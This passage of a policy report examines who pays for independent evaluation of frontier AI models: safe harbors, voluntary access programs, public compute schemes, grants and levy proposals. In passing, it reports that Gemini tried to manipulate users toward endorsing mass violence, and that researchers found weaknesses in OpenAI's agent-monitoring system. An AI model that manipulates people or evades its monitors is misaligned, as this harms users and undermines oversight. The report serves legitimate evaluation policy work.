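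**Legal protection.** People who test AI systems mostly lack the established rules that testers of ordinary software can often rely on, which cover what they may test and whom to tell about flaws. At a workshop in October 2024, many speakers called for "safe harbors", which would protect people who test AI systems in good faith from legal action and account bans. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that his way of reporting flaws was improvised, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He also said that a flaw in a developer's API affects every company that builds on it, so it isn't clear whom a researcher should tell.

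Offering a safe harbor requires almost no compute from the developer, and it could help a researcher who studies jailbreaks more than doubling the grant would.

### Promises and legal duties

All of these programs are voluntary, and developers can start, change or end them quickly. METR was working inside Anthropic within weeks of Amodei's pledge. OpenAI's credit program stopped taking applications until February 2025, and Altman's "employee-like access" was much narrower by November. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary. It includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI describes its four pilots as part of that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

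The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act recommends it for the largest developers' models but does not require it, according to NPR. The accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and adequate resources. Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly.

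These commitments cover several terms that credit programs lack, but they are loosely worded. The code allows "appropriate" access to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and doesn't define these standards. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Under their proposal, a developer could meet the lowest standard by letting evaluators send prompts and giving them very little information.

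US lawmakers have concentrated on who may evaluate AI models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the government license independent verification organizations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two related bills. One sets up a framework for such organizations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills, according to CNBC.

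Even a licensed evaluator has a reason to please the company it reviews if that company chooses and pays it. Andrew Freedman, whose group Fathom helped draft parts of the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Oversight would help only if the government checked the quality of the evaluations and was willing to withdraw licenses.

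Requiring developers to provide free compute would probably cost them little. In the earlier example with an invented rate limit, an evaluator on a private connection used at most about $77,400 of tokens at list price over 20 business days. Ten evaluators would use at most about $774,000, and the developer's own cost would be lower. Staff time, release delays and the risk of leaks are likely to be greater burdens, so a law that dealt only with compute would leave out what developers are most reluctant to give.

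Free compute from the developer, even if the law required it, would also not cover the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic said it was funding Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

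## Can public and philanthropic money pay for independent compute?

A funder can give outside researchers processors or tokens. With processors, a university can run open-weight models and study their internals, but it can't run GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights. Researchers who want to test those models need tokens from the developer or from a cloud company that sells them on the developer's behalf.

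California's public universities are paying for their own AI systems. CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) describes campus systems built on open-weight models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and Llama. UC San Diego has the most advanced one. Zachary Johnson, who directs its AI strategy, says these models are adequate for the "vast majority of users", but that some computer scientists and heavy users may need commercial ones. People who evaluate frontier models are in this second group. Campus hardware has one advantage for research because no company can change the model in the middle of an experiment.

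Some safety research requires processors. In October 2025, Marketplace reported on EleutherAI, a non-profit that wanted to study how to stop a model from giving bioweapon instructions. It couldn't access the internals of a commercial frontier model, so it used grants and donated cloud services to build its own models from scratch.

### Shared processors

The main US scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and more than 25 private partners contribute computing time, data and models. Most of the sizes in this table come from a comparison of public schemes by the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a public computing cluster in California.

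| Scheme | Intended users | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | US researchers and students | about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips | Over 800 projects by September 2026 |
| CalCompute | Not yet decided | None yet | Waiting for state money in May 2026 |
| Empire AI | A consortium of New York universities | $400 million | Pilot under way in October 2025 |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK-based researchers | £300 million | Largest machine, Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 |
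| EuroHPC | European researchers, free of charge | €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 | 15 "AI factories" due by 2026 |

The coalition calls NAIRR's 5,000 chips insufficient for national needs. For the largest models it is clearly right, though it has an interest in saying so. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. The whole pilot could hold fewer than 400 copies, and doing so would leave no chips for other science.

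For experiments on small models, 5,000 chips are plenty. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, each of the agents' 1,601 attempts trained a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. Together they used about 800 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what 5,000 chips provide in a day. A lack of public hardware shouldn't stop an outside group from doing this kind of work, although the group would still need tokens to use frontier models as research agents.

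NSF does not expect to match the companies. In January 2026, Ellen Zegura, then acting head of its computer science division, said that NSF "will be priced out of" capabilities at the very highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants many researchers to have access just below that level, so that they can try promising ideas at a larger scale. That makes sense for developing alignment methods, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to find out how dangerous the newest closed model is.

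NAIRR's future is also uncertain. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center for it, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, but Congress had still not made NAIRR permanent, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. A month earlier, NSF had announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. NSF's share pays for coordination, staff and training, and states, universities, companies and philanthropists are supposed to contribute the resources for the computers.

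CalCompute has made little progress without a budget. California's governor signed it into law in September 2025 as a publicly owned computing cluster, to be based at the University of California if possible. But under the California Government Code, the section creating it takes effect only once the legislature provides money. A 14-member consortium then has to design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition said the state had not appointed any members, and in August the state's tracker, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still listed no report.

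About 20 community college districts and university campuses in California already share AI computing over the state's research network, and Cal Poly San Luis Obispo built a data center with a $3 million donation. The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to expand their own system.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, is much smaller than the national schemes but closer to what safety researchers need. It uses a $9 million NSF grant to run large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely. Researchers share each copy of a model, so nobody has to rent a dozen or more chips for a few prompts. This removes much of the cost barrier to studying large open-weight models, but it doesn't make closed models easier to study.

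### Grants that can buy tokens

Hanna Hajishirzi, who works on fully open models at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, told Marketplace that governments need to build new infrastructure and probably subsidize commercial providers. NSF already does some of this through CloudBank, which gives researchers access to commercial cloud services and AI models. NSF awarded CloudBank $20 million in April 2025 to support about 500 projects a year for five years, according to Biz New Orleans' *National Science Foundation Expands Access to the Cloud*.

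That averages $8,000 per project, before deducting CloudBank's own expenses. It is eight times the standard credit grant from OpenAI or Anthropic, but less than it costs to run one agent through PaperBench. Researchers apply through NSF's programs, so developers don't choose which researchers to support.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project makes much larger grants. Its awards in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute can add cloud computing and API credits. At the launch, the UK government said that Amazon's cloud business would provide up to £5 million in cloud credits. In February 2026, total funding reached £27 million, and the first 60 projects received grants, from more than 800 applications. A second round was due to follow, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

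Even the smallest of these grants is worth more than 50 standard credit grants, though it may also have to cover salaries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total. Because governments and other donors supplied the rest, a researcher with one of these grants depends less on OpenAI than one who uses its credits. But the fund's managers still have some reason to keep a large contributor happy.

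### Money for the evaluators themselves

Foundations and individual donors have given the most to a few established non-profits. METR's first large grant came in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the think tank RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). RAND (2024) said the two organizations would test each new generation of frontier models before release and share their tools so that newer organizations could start more cheaply.

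In August 2026, METR announced $71 million in commitments. According to its *Updates*, it plans to use the money to study what AI systems can do on their own, track whether they speed up their own development, test companies' monitoring systems, assess risks and investigate incidents.

Comparing that sum with the $13.6 million METR received in 2024 may overstate METR's growth, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. The Audacious award alone was larger than METR's total for 2024, so at least part of it must have counted toward later years.

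METR's listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It turns down money from frontier developers and donations from their employees.

Epoch AI's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *Funders* page lists a general grant of $22.7 million from October 2026 and a separate $600,000 from July for computing. The $600,000 would pay for about 29 official runs of FrontierMath Erdős, at up to $20,400 each, or at most two searches like Epoch's larger one, which cost over $220,000. Epoch also does paid work for developers. In 2026 it audited FrontierMath data for OpenAI and evaluated a mathematics system for Google DeepMind.

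Smaller grants can pay for useful tests when the tests are short. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. Such tests use conversations, which cost far less than agent runs lasting days.

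Donors can also have ties to developers. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a widely shared claim from September 2026 that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR. Protos had not verified the claim, and METR's incomplete list of donors doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. His Anthropic stake is better documented. Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025, and he has said he gets no personal benefit from it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to his organization. This is a more distant conflict than Accenture's, but evaluators could easily address it by disclosing their main donors' holdings in AI companies.

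### Who can now afford the tokens?

If METR spent a tenth of its new commitments on inference, it would spend $7.1 million. That would cover thorough testing, which Cottier roughly estimates would cost millions of dollars a year. It would almost be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on tasks as long as Epoch's 19-day MirrorCode run. METR also gets free tokens, so the price of inference probably doesn't limit most of its work.

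METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said much the same before the $71 million announcement. She told Business Insider that METR already had substantial funding but struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The top salary would pay for about 50,000 runs at $10 each, the average cost per run in AISI's March cyber tests.

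Staff time is also most of the cost of some of METR's recent work. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. At METR's highest advertised salary, three weeks cost about $29,000 per person, so cheaper tokens would have made little difference to the total cost.

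A university group with an average CloudBank award could run a test of short questions many times, or about 800 of AISI's cyber runs, but it couldn't afford to repeat HAL's $40,000 comparison even once. A grant from the Alignment Project could cover that comparison, but few groups get one. The new money has therefore done the most for organizations that already had the best access to developers.

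Investors are also funding the field. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries, raised $40 million in August 2026, according to CNBC. But investors want a return, so this money will mostly pay for tests that customers will buy, and there is no obvious customer for a long search for rare failures that makes a popular model look bad.

### Four proposals

Policymakers and researchers could change who pays for inference in several ways.

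| Proposal | Who pays | Who allocates |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers, with some help from donors | An independent non-profit |
| Levy | Developers, by law | A public body |
| Sale at running cost | The evaluator, while the developer gives up its profit | The developer, unless a law says who qualifies |
| API access as part of a grant | A public or private funder | The funder |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large developer pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, into a common fund. At the spending levels the paper cites, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The plan resembles the origin of Germany's TÜV organizations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed a worker, more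 than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, which became the first TÜV.

The fund, not the developer, would select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators who work with one developer would have to rotate after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. This would be a big improvement on the present arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture. Koivula and Tlaie compare the risk to Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees.

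The sums look large enough to pay for inference. A contribution of $10 million would pay for about 31 comparisons the size of HAL with eight repeats, at $320,000 per comparison. Most of the fund would probably go to salaries, though, and money alone wouldn't persuade a developer to give evaluators access to an unreleased model. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators must have sufficient access, so the fund would have to make access a condition of membership.

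The strongest objection is that membership would be voluntary. A developer that disliked the fund's findings could leave, or threaten to, and the managers would know this when they chose evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the initial funding. To be fair, the formula would also have to count spending on rented chips, because some developers rent most of their chips from cloud companies and have little capital spending of their own.

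A government could solve the membership problem by making the contributions a compulsory levy. A developer couldn't stop paying because of a harsh report, and a public body would decide which evaluators got the money. If the law reserved the revenue for evaluation, evaluators also wouldn't have to wait for a legislature to approve funding every year, the step at which CalCompute stalled.

Evaluators funded by a compulsory levy on AI developers may still not be independent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees that fund much of its review of new medicines, and critics have long argued that these fees make the agency too eager to satisfy the industry. A levy for AI evaluation would have the same weakness if developers could negotiate its size or how it was spent. Evaluators would also depend on the government, which may want a leading domestic company's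 model to pass.

The most serious objection to a levy is political. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for "self-policing" and signaled that he will leave their companies alone, so a federal levy looks unlikely for now. A levy in one state or in Europe would reach only developers that do business there, though all the large American ones do.

**Sale at running cost.** Suppose again that a developer's running cost is a third of its list price. If a public funder buys $1 million of tokens at list price, about $667,000 goes to the company under test as profit and overhead. If the developer had to sell at running cost, the funder would keep that money.

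An evaluator who pays even a reduced price is less indebted to the developer than one who accepts free tokens. But if the developer decides who qualifies for the discount, it can still withdraw the discount from a critic. To prevent this, a law or an independent body would have to set the criteria.

This proposal is hard to enforce, because only the developer knows what its tokens cost. When chips are scarce, the developer could also count lost sales as part of the "running cost", which could bring the price back to the list price. A fixed discount would be easier to check. OpenAI already sells GPT-6.2 Astra at half price in batch mode to customers who can wait, so half price is probably not below its running cost. A rule that gave qualified evaluators the same rate without the wait would be a reasonable start, and it would help most with long agent runs, for which batch mode is impractical.

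The public money that would go to developers is small next to what universities already pay them for ordinary use, though some people may object to giving them any. Cal State has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million through 2029, which is more than the Alignment Project's total funding. The University of California will pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year for basic tools, with more advanced models at a discount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026). The university announced that deal in the same week that California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public.

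An evaluator who buys tokens from a developer is much less compromised than one whom the developer pays. A company that has raised tens of billions of dollars doesn't need the sale, and the evaluator doesn't lose income by giving a harsh assessment. The good argument against paying list price is that it wastes scarce research money.

Gringras and Salahshoor, who found that most academic papers test outdated models, want funders to provide API access and to make grants conditional on full disclosure of what researchers tested. They have written a 13-item checklist for such disclosure, which is often incomplete. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

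Paying for model access would be cheap for public and philanthropic funders in the case of ordinary academic papers. At $400 per paper, enough for 1,000 short questions to a reasoning model, access for all 18,574 papers in one study would have cost about $7.4 million over more than four years. Researchers would apply to their funder instead of the developer, so a developer couldn't favor friendly applicants. As with developers' own credits, researchers would get only public models and would have to follow the usage policy.

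The strongest objection is that free tokens would change little if researchers test old models mainly out of habit and because publication is slow. Requiring disclosure would still be worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and lets readers see how old the model was.

Funders would also need spending caps and decent security, because stolen access is worth money. METR said in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier that year. A flat allowance of $400 per paper would be far too small for agent research, because one HAL-sized comparison costs as much as a hundred of those allowances. The funder would have to decide which few groups get to run one.
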